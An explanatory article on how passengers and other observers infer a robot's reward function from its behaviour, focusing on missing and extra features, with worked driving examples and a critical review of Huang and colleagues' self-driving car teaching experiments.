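# When a robot's reward features differ from the features people attend to

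## How people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour

A self-driving car chooses manoeuvres that maximise its objective, or reward function, which scores every possible stretch of driving. Passengers do not see this function, so they infer what the car optimises from how it speeds up, brakes and changes lanes, and use that to guess what it will do next. People who work beside a warehouse robot or own a robot vacuum do much the same. Their guesses can be wrong because they have seen too little of the robot's behaviour or reasoned badly from what they saw. They can also be wrong because of feature mismatch, which occurs when a person explains the behaviour by one set of features while the objective scores another.

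*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger whose car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car could speed up and merge ahead of another car, but its objective scores that as too dangerous, so it brakes hard and merges behind. A passenger who already knows that the car drives defensively expects the braking, but a new passenger may be frightened by it. She will probably conclude that the car gives more weight to staying clear of other traffic than to saving a few seconds. She is inferring the rate at which the car trades one quantity for the other, which is sensible provided those two quantities are what the car was trading.

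### A score made of features and weights

Researchers usually write a robot's objective as a weighted sum, R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ, or R = θ·φ for short. Each φᵢ is a reward feature, a measurable aspect of behaviour such as closeness to other cars, harshness of braking or delay, and each θᵢ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. A negative weight penalises its feature. The robot adds up R over a whole trajectory (its path through space and time) and follows the trajectory with the highest total.

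Huang and colleagues point out that writing a driving objective as a plain sum of features loses no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as needed. For example, the rule "never pass a cyclist with less than a metre to spare" can be a single feature that equals 1 when the car breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The form is still in common use, including in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Because features are this flexible, everything difficult about specifying the objective lies in the list of features rather than in the arithmetic.

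Suppose the car in the lane change scores its options only on closeness and delay. Merging behind has a closeness of 1 and a delay of 4, while merging ahead has a closeness of 3 and a delay of 1. With weights of −2 on closeness and −1 on delay, merging behind scores −6 and merging ahead scores −7, so the car brakes and merges behind. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the scores to −60 and −70, but the car still brakes. With weights of −1 on both features, merging behind scores −5 and merging ahead scores −4, so the car cuts in ahead. The choice switches where closeness weighs one and a half times as much as delay.

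The robot's behaviour depends on the ratios between the weights, which are its trade-offs, and not on their absolute size. Researchers therefore fix the size by convention. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) require the weight vector to have length 1. This also rules out the useless objective in which every weight is zero and all behaviours are equally good.

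### From behaviour back to weights

Planning derives behaviour from the weights of an objective. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring an objective from behaviour that it assumes is optimal. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and roboticists have mostly used it to let a machine learn from a human expert.

A robot's behaviour rarely identifies a single objective, because many objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own objective, even if it never recovers that objective. A passenger in a self-driving car has a harder task, because she wants to predict what the car will do in traffic she has not yet seen it handle. Two objectives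 that both explain the lane change she just saw may lead to different behaviour in that traffic.

Huang and colleagues have the robot act and the person infer its objective, which broadly matches what people do. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review psychological research on how people infer others' beliefs, goals and desires from their actions, and note that designers can use the same models to anticipate how people will interpret a machine. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, provides more direct evidence. Narayan taught participants how two simulated robots behave on small grids, then grouped the participants by how they reasoned. Those whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predicted the robots' behaviour best. IRL therefore describes the good learners, and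 the need to group participants suggests that many people reason differently. Narayan also drew mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons so that participants would not rely on what they already believed about mud, so the results may not carry over to passengers, who already have beliefs about driving.

### Exact and approximate observers

To turn this into something one can calculate with, Huang and colleagues model the observer, the person who watches and infers, as a Bayesian. She starts with a prior P(θ), which says how plausible she finds each candidate set of weights before she has seen anything, and then updates it:

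P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) P(θ)

P(behaviour | θ) is the likelihood, or how strongly she would expect this behaviour from a robot with weights θ. If she watches several episodes, she multiplies their likelihoods together. Huang and colleagues assume only that real passengers understand the trade-offs qualitatively, not that they do this calculation explicitly or could write down θ.

Models of the observer differ in the likelihood they use. An exact observer gives a candidate θ a likelihood of 1 if no other trajectory would have scored higher under θ than the observed one, and 0 otherwise. For example, the passenger in the car above might start with three equally plausible candidates, in which closeness weighs 1, 2 or 4 times as much as delay. The car then brakes and merges behind. Under the ratio of 1 it should have cut in, so she permanently rules out that candidate and splits her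 belief evenly between 2 and 4. If the road had been empty, all three candidates would have led to the same driving, and she would have learned nothing about which was correct.

An exact observer must distinguish a perfect manoeuvre from one that is slightly worse. A person in a passenger seat can hardly do this, because she doesn't know the exact trajectory or the exact state of the traffic. An approximate observer keeps candidate objectives under which the behaviour was nearly optimal, or only lowers their probability. Huang and colleagues model this observer in two ways. In the cut-off version, she discards a candidate only if the behaviour she saw lies further than some tolerance τ from the candidate's own best trajectory. In the graded version, she discards nothing and multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(−λd), where d is that distance and λ sets how strongly she penalises it.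 The cut-off version is equivalent to the exact observer when the tolerance is zero and distance is measured in score.

In the example, keep the weight on delay at −1. Under the ratio of 1, merging behind scores −5 against a best possible −4, a shortfall of 1. An observer with a tolerance of 1 or more keeps all three candidates and has learned nothing from the braking. A graded observer with λ = 1 cuts the first candidate to about 16% and raises the other two to about 42% each. (For her the absolute size of the weights matters again, because doubling every weight doubles every shortfall. Whoever builds the model has to settle the size and λ together.)

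Nearness can also be measured by something other than score. Huang and colleagues try distance on the road, on the theory that people confuse trajectories that look alike, and a coarser measure that treats all trajectories with the same strategy, such as merging behind, as identical. The choice of measure can change whether an observer rules out a candidate. Merging behind and merging ahead score nearly the same under the ratio of 1 but look very different, so an observer who goes by appearances would quickly drop that candidate. Huang and colleagues tested which version comes closest to real people by having participants watch a simulated car.

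A robot with a model of the observer can also choose what to show her. In algorithmic teaching, the teacher predicts how the learner will update on each possible example, then picks the examples after which she should put the most probability on the true θ. Early work taught machines. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a scheme by Cakmak and Lopes in which the teacher picks the starting situations that leave an IRL learner least uncertain. For human learners, Lee, Admoni and Simmons give the example of a delivery robot with a penalty of 3 for crossing mud and 1 for each step. It first takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud. The viewer now knows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, and may well expect the robot to take a four-step detour around a wider patch. So the robot next shows that case and drives straight through,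 which tells her that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests between the demonstrations and used the answers to update the model of the learner's beliefs. This cut the regret in people's test answers (how much less reward their predicted routes earned than the best route) by 43% compared with a baseline.

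### Where the features come in

All of this assumes that the observer knows the features φ, even though she is uncertain about their weights θ. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the human knows the features relevant to the task, and a footnote leaves it to future work to study how a person and a robot might come to agree on which features are important. The mud example makes the stronger assumption that the viewer knows everything about the robot's decision problem except the weights.

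Assuming that the person knows the robot's features is a reasonable starting point. It leaves her only the weights to infer, and it gives the experimenter a correct answer to measure her against. But a real passenger isn't told the features and has to guess them, which is harder because the weighted sum allows features as intricate as the designer likes. Researchers noticed this gap early. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) mentions that a human and a robot with different senses may view the world differently. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), which extends the 2017 work, names the shared-feature assumption as a leading limitation. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that what robots learn to represent often fails to capture what people care about.

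A person's attended features are the features she considers when she explains or judges the robot's behaviour. Feature mismatch is any difference between these and the robot's reward features, and it comes in three forms.

A missing feature is one that is part of the robot's objective but that the person does not attend to. If the car's objective penalises sharp changes of speed, and the passenger thinks only about gaps and delay, then her account leaves out how hard the car brakes. An extra feature is one she attends to that is not in the objective. For example, if the other vehicle was a lorry, she might decide that the car hangs back from lorries, even though its objective treats lorries and hatchbacks the same.

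The remaining form of mismatch, in which the robot and the person use the same feature but measure it differently, is easier to overlook. The simulated car in the 2017 study tracks its distance to another car, as any passenger would. But it uses a bell-shaped penalty that stretches along the other car's direction of travel, so a given gap behind that car is penalised more than the same gap beside it. A passenger who thinks in plain metres is measuring something different, and no weight on plain distance can reproduce the stretched penalty. Some differences of measure are harmless. If she thought in feet and the car computed in metres, a different weight would account for the conversion and her predictions would be the same.

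*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) provides a compact notation for much of this. The learner receives Aφ in place of φ, where the matrix A represents the learner's view of the world. If A only deletes entries, the learner has missing features. A more general A can weight or blend the features. The notation doesn't cover the stretched penalty if the learner has only the plain distance, because no matrix turns one into the other.

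A feature mismatch is a different fault from a wrong weight on a shared feature. A passenger who knows that the car trades closeness against delay, but thinks the ratio is 4 when it is 2, still has the true objective among her candidates, and well-chosen examples can lead her to it. If she is missing a feature that affects the car's objective, no choice of weights will give her the true one. The distinction is less sharp if she considers a feature the car ignores, because she can in principle discover that its weight is zero. The two faults can be hard for an observer to tell apart. Merker and colleagues describe this difficulty in the reverse case, where a robot learns from a person. The person shows the robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at varying distances, and the robot cannot tell whether the person gives the laptop no weight or was not attending to it.

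A wrong belief about what the robot *can* do is different from a wrong belief about its objective. Suppose the passenger thinks that the car accelerates too slowly to merge ahead. Then she can't infer anything about its caution from the braking, because she believes it had no alternative. Huang's thesis models objective and capability separately in the likelihood, for robots that fail at a task because, say, an object is too heavy to lift. Each step of the behaviour has one factor for how good the action is under the supposed objective and another for whether the resulting movement is physically possible. A person who has every feature and weight right can still mispredict the robot if she has the second factor wrong.

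## What a missing or extra feature does to the inference

An example with invented numbers shows how a missing feature distorts what an observer infers. Suppose a car minimises closeness + delay + braking, each with a weight of 1. This sum is the car's score with the sign reversed. The passenger attends to closeness and delay but overlooks braking. She watches the car change lanes in two scenes.

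| Option | Closeness | Delay | Braking | Car's cost | Cost without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1, merge in front | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scene 1, merge behind | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Scene 2, merge in front | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scene 2, merge behind | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The car merges in front in scene 1 and behind in scene 2. Both choices follow from the same objective.

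### How the true trade-off drops out

Suppose the passenger is an exact observer. In scene 1 she sees the car accept 2 units of closeness to save 1 unit of delay. That makes sense to her only if delay weighs at least twice as much as closeness, so she permanently rules out the true ratio of 1:1. The car looks aggressive to her, although it cut in only because merging behind would have required hard braking.

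She is also unlikely to notice her mistake from the ride itself. The car rejected the option that involved hard braking, so she never felt it. To take the braking into account, she would have to imagine the manoeuvre the car avoided.

In scene 2 she expects the car to merge in front again, because if delay weighs at least twice as much as closeness, merging behind has a penalty of at least 3, compared with 2 for merging in front. But the car merges behind, which is optimal only if delay weighs at most 4/3 as much as closeness. No ratio meets both conditions, so every candidate has a probability of zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A real passenger would have to decide either that the car is erratic or that she has overlooked something.

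Analysts of medical records face the same choice. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors chose badly a quarter of the time. But the records are equally consistent with every doctor having chosen well, using a measurement that nobody wrote down. A rule based only on the recorded data cannot reproduce different treatments for two patients with identical records. Which explanation an analyst prefers depends on whether she trusts the records or the doctors more, just as a passenger's choice depends on how far he already trusts the car.

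### Why repetition makes it worse

An approximate observer doesn't rule out every candidate, but the missing feature still misleads her. Suppose she expects the car to choose each option with probability proportional to e^(−cost), so that it usually takes the lower-cost option but sometimes errs. She considers two ratios of closeness to delay, 1:1 and 1:3, and initially treats them as equally likely.

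In scene 1, she thinks that under a ratio of 1:1, merging in front has a cost of 2 and merging behind has a cost of 1. She therefore gives merging in front a probability of e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹), or about 27%. Under 1:3, she thinks the costs are 2 and 3, so the probability is about 73%. When the car merges in front, her belief in the true ratio, 1:1, falls from 50% to 27%. A second scene of the same kind lowers it to 12%, and a third to 5%.

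She treats each lane change as new evidence about closeness and delay, but braking, which she overlooked, decided all of them, so more rides through similar traffic make her more certain of the wrong answer.

A contrasting scene can help correct her inference. Neither option in scene 2 involves braking, so leaving braking out can't distort what she infers from that scene. She gives merging behind a probability of about 62% under a 1:1 ratio and only 8% under 1:3. If she sees scene 1 once and then scene 2, her belief in the true ratio recovers to about 75%. If she sees scene 1 twice first, it recovers only to about 53%.

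The passenger's long-run belief depends on how often she sees each scene. Each repeat of scene 1 multiplies the odds on the true ratio by about 0.37, and each repeat of scene 2, the contrasting scene, multiplies them by about 8.2. If more than roughly 68% of the lane changes she watches resemble scene 1, her belief in the true ratio tends towards zero as she keeps riding, and if the share is smaller, it tends towards certainty.

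### Where the cost of braking goes

In scene 1, braking is three times the delay. If that held in all traffic, the car's cost would equal closeness + 4 × delay. A passenger who inferred a ratio of 1:4 would then predict every lane change correctly, even though the true ratio is 1:1. She would be attributing the cost of braking to delay, because the two rise and fall together.

More generally, if braking always equals k times the delay, delay appears to have a weight of

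(true weight on delay) + k × (true weight on braking).

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A regression that leaves out a relevant variable shifts its effect onto the included variables that correlate with it, and the size of the shift is the same kind of product. When the correlation is weaker, or when several attended features vary with the overlooked one, the overlooked feature's effect shifts less cleanly onto the attended features.

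The direction of the error depends on which option the overlooked feature accompanies. Suppose merging in front would force the car to brake hard behind the next vehicle. That option has a closeness of 2 and a braking of 3, while merging behind has only a delay of 3. The car merges behind because the total penalty is 3 rather than 5. The same passenger now concludes that closeness weighs at least one and a half times as much as delay, so the car looks timid. The same objective and overlooked feature can therefore make a car look reckless in one city and over-cautious in another.

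Her wrong ratio predicts correctly only while braking keeps the same relation to delay. Scene 2 breaks that relation, so her prediction for that scene is wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a similar failure in machine learners, where a learned reward fits test data well but still produces poor behaviour when a robot optimises it.

Teaching the passenger the true ratio would not solve the problem by itself. In scene 1, if she believes the true ratio of 1:1 but ignores braking, she expects the car to merge behind, and it merges in front. In similar traffic, she would predict the car better with the false ratio of 1:3. So testing whether she has learned the trade-off between closeness and delay can give a different result from testing whether she can predict the car.

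Economists have studied the same error in people who try to predict other people. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, imagines a student who wants to know who will be friendly in conversation. Everyone is friendly at play and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their occupation, but the student never notices the setting, and he meets professors mostly at work. Half of his encounters are at work, split evenly between professors and others. The rest are at play, 40% of the total with non-professors and 10% with professors. He comes to expect friendliness from 0.4/0.65, or 62%, of non-professors and from 0.1/0.35, or 29%, of professors. More encounters don't correct his error. They bring his estimates closer to these figures, which are the true frequencies for someone who records only occupation.

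The professor example is a theoretical model, but Graeber (2023), in *Inattentive Inference*, found a related error in controlled experiments. When a signal had several causes, participants read too much into the cause that affected their payoff and neglected the others. A shopper might similarly treat a review as evidence about the product and forget the reviewer's taste. Effort and ability did not explain the errors. Drawing attention to the neglected cause changed how much people misattributed, while changing what they stood to lose by being inattentive did not, which supports the idea that people leave causes out without realising it. The experiments show that this mechanism exists in people, but they did not involve robots, so they don't show how strongly it affects passengers.

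### Whether the observer finds out

The passenger could avoid the error if she suspected, even slightly, that braking matters and also judged how hard the car would have had to brake in the manoeuvre it rejected. Suppose she gives a 1% probability to the car's true objective, which includes braking, and divides the rest equally between the two ratios that leave out braking. After she has seen each scene four times, her belief in the true objective has risen to about 70%.

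A person who gives braking no thought has no such route. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models people who record only what their current theory treats as relevant. They drop a theory only when what they have noticed is far more likely under a compelling alternative. Errors that neglect a relevant factor tend to persist in this model, because people don't record the information that would reveal the error. The result depends on the person giving the true explanation zero weight. With even a tiny weight on it, she would discover the error in the long run, which agrees with the calculation above.

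The size of an error is a poor guide to how soon someone will discover it. In a version of Schwartzstein's model where attention fluctuates, the learner eventually notices the overlooked factor, and does so sooner if events are hard to explain without it. But a person can be badly biased and still find everything easy to explain. The passenger whose traffic consists entirely of scene 1 is an example. A ratio of 1:4 gives delay four times its true relative weight, yet the car never surprises her.

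An analyst with a full record of behaviour can look for missing features. Benac and colleagues first infer a reward from the recorded data alone, then hold it fixed and add the smallest adjustments, one set for each episode, that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. In a simulated navigation task, the expert turned left or right at a junction depending on a hidden variable. Standard IRL, given only positions, matched 67.9% of the expert's actions around the junction, and the adjusted model matched 99.6%. The adjustments grew with the amount of missing information, from an average size of 1.2 with one hidden binary variable to 2.7 with two independent ones.

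The better fit alone doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because an adjustment large enough to encode every action would fit any behaviour perfectly, including carelessness. The method assumes that the expert acted well and measures how much hidden information that assumption requires. A passenger who trusts her car could reason in the same way, but she would learn only how much information is missing and where, not which feature it is.

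### A feature that the car ignores

An extra feature harms an exact observer's inference less than a missing one does. Suppose now that the car minimises only closeness + delay. In scene 1 it merges behind, which gives a total of 1 rather than 2. The passenger already knows that these two features each have a weight of 1, but she believes that braking may also count, with some weight b that is zero or more.

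She assigns a penalty of 1 + 3b to merging behind and 2 to merging in front, so the car's choice to merge behind is optimal as long as b is at most 1/3. She can therefore rule out larger weights, but she can't tell which of the remaining weights, which include the true value of zero, is correct.

This uncertainty matters when she has to predict something new. Suppose she settles on a braking weight of b = 0.3, then sees a scene where merging in front has a closeness of 2, while merging behind has a delay of 1 and braking of 6. She calculates a total penalty of 2.8 for merging behind and 2 for merging in front, so she expects the car to merge in front. But the car's objective doesn't include braking, so it merges behind. She learns from this that b can be at most 1/6, and a scene with harsher braking would lower that limit further. No scene can rule out b = 0, because that is the weight in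 the car's real objective and is always consistent with what the car does.

So it matters how a researcher decides that someone has understood the robot. When Huang's thesis simulates observers with extra features, it accepts any weight on those features as long as the trade-offs among the robot's own features are right, though it notes that this may be too lenient for real use. The passenger with a braking weight of 0.3 would pass this test because she has closeness and delay exactly right, but she would still mispredict the car.

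An extra feature can also seem to explain a choice that a real feature caused. Suppose the vehicle in the next lane is a lorry, and the passenger thinks the car's reward may include a penalty for merging in front of lorries. Merging in front has a closeness of 2, merging behind has a delay of 1, and the car merges behind. If she ignored the lorry, she would conclude that delay weighs at most twice as much as closeness. If she allows for a lorry penalty, delay could weigh ten times as much as closeness, provided the penalty is large enough, so the trade-off between the two is also left undetermined.

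An approximate observer may even grow more confident in the false feature. Suppose the passenger knows that closeness and delay each have a weight of 1, and she thinks the penalty for merging in front of a lorry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each time the car merges behind a lorry, she becomes slightly more confident that the penalty is 1, because that would make the car's choice more probable. After five such scenes, she thinks there is about a 72% chance that the penalty is 1. This happens because she expects the car to make occasional mistakes, but it always takes its best option.

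She can correct this by watching the car merge in front of a lorry when merging behind it would mean a longer delay. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues argue that people tend to discover this sort of error, where they draw a distinction that makes no difference. A passenger who thinks lorries matter will keep track of what the car does around lorries and around other vehicles, which lets her find out that it treats them alike. A passenger who overlooks braking has no such record to learn from. The argument comes from a model in which people can freely recall whatever they consider useful, so real passengers may take longer to discover the error or never discover it.

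Bobu and colleagues tell designers that a robot's representation of a task should capture every aspect relevant to the person's objective and leave out irrelevant aspects that merely correlate with it. These two requirements correspond to the two faults, and the examples suggest that an observer's representation needs to meet both as well.

### When a mismatch does no harm

An overlooked feature has no effect on the inference if it takes the same value in every option. If both manoeuvres in scene 2 required 3 units of braking, the car would add 3 to each cost and the difference would stay the same, so an exact observer would rule out the same candidates as before. For an approximate observer who uses e^(−cost), the extra braking multiplies both terms by e⁻³, which cancels when she works out the probabilities.

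A feature can also vary between the options without changing which one is best. Suppose merging in front has a closeness of 2, and merging behind has a delay of 1 and braking of 0.5. The car merges behind whether or not braking counts, so an exact observer who overlooks it keeps the true ratio. Overlooking it slightly affects an approximate observer, because she also considers how much better one option is than the other. If she starts with equal belief in 1:1 and 1:3, she ends with 73% on the true ratio, compared with 77% if she had known about the braking.

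Both conditions must hold in the scenes she will need to predict as well as in those she has watched. A passenger who has seen only scene 2 has learned nothing false but will still be wrong about scene 1. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla bound the loss in the general case with a measure they call teaching risk.

Benac and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In their navigation tasks, standard IRL matched nearly 100% of the expert's actions away from the junctions, where the hidden variable made no difference to the best action. In hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure, a model given only the time step matched 54.8% of the clinicians' decisions. Adding features that barely predict treatment raised this to 55.2%, while adding all the recorded features raised it to 63.2%. These figures measure how well the model matched actions, not whether it recovered the right weights.

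In driving, a missing feature often changes which option is best. When Huang dropped acceleration from the simulated car's objective, the best trajectory changed in half of the scenes chosen as teaching examples. In 21% of them, the car's strategy changed, for example from merging behind to merging in front. A single scene where the trajectory changes can lead an exact observer to rule out the true trade-off. If each scene independently had an even chance of ruling it out, the true trade-off would remain after three scenes only one time in eight.

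## Simulated and human observers of a self-driving car

In 2017, Huang and colleagues built a driving simulator and used it to teach simulated observers, and then people, what one particular car was optimising. Their work bears on two questions that an invented scene can't answer: how often a mismatch would mislead passengers in traffic, and whether real people reason as the scene assumes. They envisaged a short training session before someone's first ride, in which a few well-chosen clips could replace hours or days of getting used to the car. Their 2019 journal version added a richer model of the learner and an analysis of what happens when the teacher's model of the learner is wrong. Huang's thesis from the same year sets out that analysis in full, including the simulations of feature mismatch.

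### The car, the scenes and the candidate objectives

Every scene has the robot car and one other vehicle on a three-lane highway. The robot car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to move into the right lane or to keep driving forward. The other vehicle can start in any of the three lanes, at any of 16 distances and 13 speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes to one of four new speeds over one of four lengths of time. These combinations give 21,216 scenes, which fall into four types.

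| Type | Scenes | Situation | The car's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | The other vehicle is in the lane the car has to enter | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The other vehicle is ahead in the car's own lane | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | The other vehicle is behind in the car's own lane | Change lanes, or speed up |
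| Other | 14,144 | The car can reach its goal without dealing with the other vehicle | Merge or drive forward, as the goal requires |

In two thirds of the scenes, the car never has to choose between its own progress and the other vehicle, so an observer learns little from watching it.

The car's objective has five reward features, shown here with their weights: closeness to the other vehicle (−64), acceleration or braking (−0.1), deviation from the starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). Huang and colleagues scaled the last four features to run from 0 to 1, so their weights can be compared. Acceleration and turning each count a tenth as much as deviation from the starting speed. The researchers describe the car as not overly cautious about other vehicles.

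A simulated observer starts by assigning equal probability to 1,000 candidate sets of weights. For each scene, the teaching algorithm computes how watching the car there would change the observer's belief. It picks the scene after which the observer would assign the most probability to the true objective, updates the belief, and searches again. It stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene would help. To make the search fast, the researchers computed in advance how the car would drive in each scene under each candidate set of weights, about 21 million trajectories in total.

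This method is greedy, meaning it always picks the best next scene without planning ahead. For an observer who uses a cut-off, greedy choices are provably close to the best possible, because a given scene rules out the same candidates whenever she sees it and so can never rule out more by coming later in the sequence.

There are six observer models, one exact and five approximate. The approximate observer has a cut-off version and a graded version, and each can measure the nearness of two trajectories by score, distance on the road or strategy. The two versions behave identically when strategy is the measure, because two trajectories either share a strategy or they don't, so these combinations give five distinct models.

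Huang and colleagues chose how forgiving each model was by assuming that people can learn from examples but need several. They did not measure how forgiving real people are. They tried settings from 0.00001 to 100,000, each ten times the last. For each model, they kept the setting that used the most examples while raising the probability of the true objective by at least ten percentage points after the first example.

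### Observers who know all five features

The algorithm chose a single scene for the exact observer. Every wrong candidate would have produced driving at least slightly different from the real car's in that scene, so the observer could rule them all out at once. The approximate observers needed more scenes, up to eight.

The researchers then showed every observer all the sequences, plus one of random scenes. Each observer learned best from the examples chosen for it. The exact observer identified the true objective from all seven sequences, including the random one, while the approximate observers learned very little from random scenes. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the exact observer is a poor model of people, whose success probably depends on which examples they see. The two sequences that used distance on the road worked for the widest range of observers.

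### What people learned from the clips

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At the end of the study they asked what the car's two possible goals had been and excluded the 30 people who answered wrongly. Each of the remaining 161 had watched one set of examples, chosen either for the exact observer or for one of the five approximate observers.

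Researchers have used many tests of whether people understand a robot's objective, including opinion ratings and asking people to simulate the robot's actions. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed such tests and concluded that no comprehensive test exists. Huang and colleagues chose to test prediction, because people can't write down a set of weights and find it hard to drive in someone else's style. In each of six new scenes, participants picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched. Participants scored their confidence rating if they were right and minus that rating if they were wrong.

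Someone who always reports a confidence of 5 would average −2.5 by guessing among the four options, and would have to be right 65% of the time to average 1.5. The chart of group averages in the thesis runs from −2.5 to 1.5, so even the best group was either often wrong or not very confident.

The examples chosen for the observer who uses a cut-off and judges by distance on the road worked best. People who saw them did better than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact observer (p = 0.025, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets of examples were equally good). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

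Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a wrong idea of the car's objective if that objective would have produced similar-looking driving. Comparing driving by strategy alone may be too coarse, because a car that merges just behind another vehicle makes a different impression from one that leaves plenty of room.

This result is weaker than it appears from its p-value, because the researchers tested the highest-scoring of the five models, and the best of several is more likely to beat a baseline by luck. Multiplying the p-value by five, a crude and strict correction, gives 0.125. The choice of distance measure had only a marginal effect overall (p = 0.07), and using a cut-off made no difference.

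One side of the comparison also used several clips and the other only one. Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many examples people saw and how well they did (r = 0.03). But a single clip can show only one of the car's strategies, and the strategies mattered a great deal.

### Random traffic and the need to see every strategy

Passengers normally learn from whatever traffic they happen to meet. To imitate this, the researchers showed eight random scenes to another group of people (33 recruited, 28 kept). Fewer than three of the eight would normally involve any real interaction with the other vehicle. Even so, the best algorithm's advantage over random scenes was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the exact observer's single example seemed to teach people less than the random scenes did.

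To get a typical random sequence, the researchers drew 1,000, ranked them by how much the exact observer would learn from each, and used the one in the middle. But that observer learned the true objective perfectly from it, so at least half of the sequences must have tied for first place. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the sequence was typical for people.

Huang and colleagues found that participants scored well when a test scene called for a strategy they had already seen. They did worse if they had seen only the opposite strategy than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who has only watched the car merge in front tends to expect it to always do so.

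The researchers turned this into a count of helpful examples. For each strategy, they counted how many examples of it a group had seen. If the group had seen none, they counted the examples it had seen of the opposite strategy and made that number negative. The count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), but the researchers devised it after seeing the data, so it needed a new test.

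For that test, the researchers changed the algorithm to guarantee coverage of every strategy. It chooses scenes as before until another one would barely raise the probability of the true objective, then adds the most informative scene for each strategy it has not yet shown. One new group watched these scenes, and another watched one random scene for each of the eight strategies. The researchers recruited 63 people for these two groups, kept 53, and compared them with the groups from the earlier studies.

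People who saw the algorithm's examples with coverage did better than people who saw plain random scenes (p = 0.049), but adding coverage to random scenes did not help significantly (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues call the overall effect of coverage marginal. They conclude that teaching works best when it combines coverage with a good model of the observer.

The evidence that the model adds anything to coverage is weak. Testing whether it does would require comparing the two groups that saw every strategy, and Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. One group can do significantly better than a baseline while the other doesn't, even if the two groups barely differ. They also acknowledge that they did not correct the p-value of 0.049 for the number of comparisons they ran.

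The test's design also favors coverage. It has one scene for each of the six strategies in the merging, braking and tailgating types, so anyone who had seen every strategy had a relevant example for every question.

### Simulated observers with the wrong features

In the thesis, Huang makes the simulated observers ignore either acceleration or turning but still attend to the other four features. Huang never removes closeness, deviation from the starting speed or distance from the goal, which are fundamental to driving. The teacher does not account for the mismatch and shows the same examples as before. The observer can no longer infer the car's full objective, so Huang measures how much probability the observer assigns to the candidate objective with the right trade-offs among the remaining features.

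These observers learned far less. The exact observer learned from almost none of the sequences, although she had learned from all of them when she knew all five features. Observers also no longer learned best from examples chosen for their own way of reasoning.

Dropping either the turning or the acceleration feature changes the car's best trajectory in 50% of the teaching scenes. The car's strategy changes in 14% of the scenes when turning is dropped and in 21% when acceleration is dropped. Yet these two features have the smallest weights in the objective, so a designer might think it safe to leave them out of an explanation.

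Huang treats two trajectories as different if the car's state differs at any point, so the 50% may include differences that no passenger would notice. Even these differences are enough to make an exact observer rule out the true trade-offs. An approximate observer can tolerate them, but would find a change of strategy harder to overlook. If each scene independently had a 21% chance of such a change, only about 15% of eight-scene sequences would contain none.

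The simulation measures whether observers learn the weights, not whether they can predict the car's driving. An observer who chooses a candidate with nearly the right trade-offs gets no credit, though she might predict most of the car's driving correctly. The simulation therefore shows that a missing feature seriously disrupts this kind of teaching, but it does not show how many predictions an observer would get wrong.

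To simulate observers who consider an extra feature, Huang removed acceleration or turning from the car's objective while the observers still considered all five features. The algorithm chose new examples to suit the simpler objective. These observers learned as well as observers whose features matched the car's.

That result looks reassuring mainly because Huang's criterion is lenient and accepts any weight on the extra feature. An observer who wrongly became certain that the car's reward penalizes turning could still get a perfect score, though she might do badly on the prediction test that Huang and colleagues gave to people.

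The criterion also makes the two kinds of mismatch hard to compare, because it counts several answers as right for an observer with an extra feature but only one for an observer with a missing feature. A fairer comparison would require the observer with the extra feature to learn that its weight is zero, or would ask both observers to predict the car's behaviour in new scenes. An extra feature might still be less harmful than a missing one, since it leaves the true objective among the candidates, but the simulation doesn't measure the difference.

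Huang tests only these two kinds of mismatch, one at a time. A real passenger might overlook braking, imagine that the car avoids lorries, and judge distances differently from the car, all on the same ride. Huang leaves such combinations to future work.

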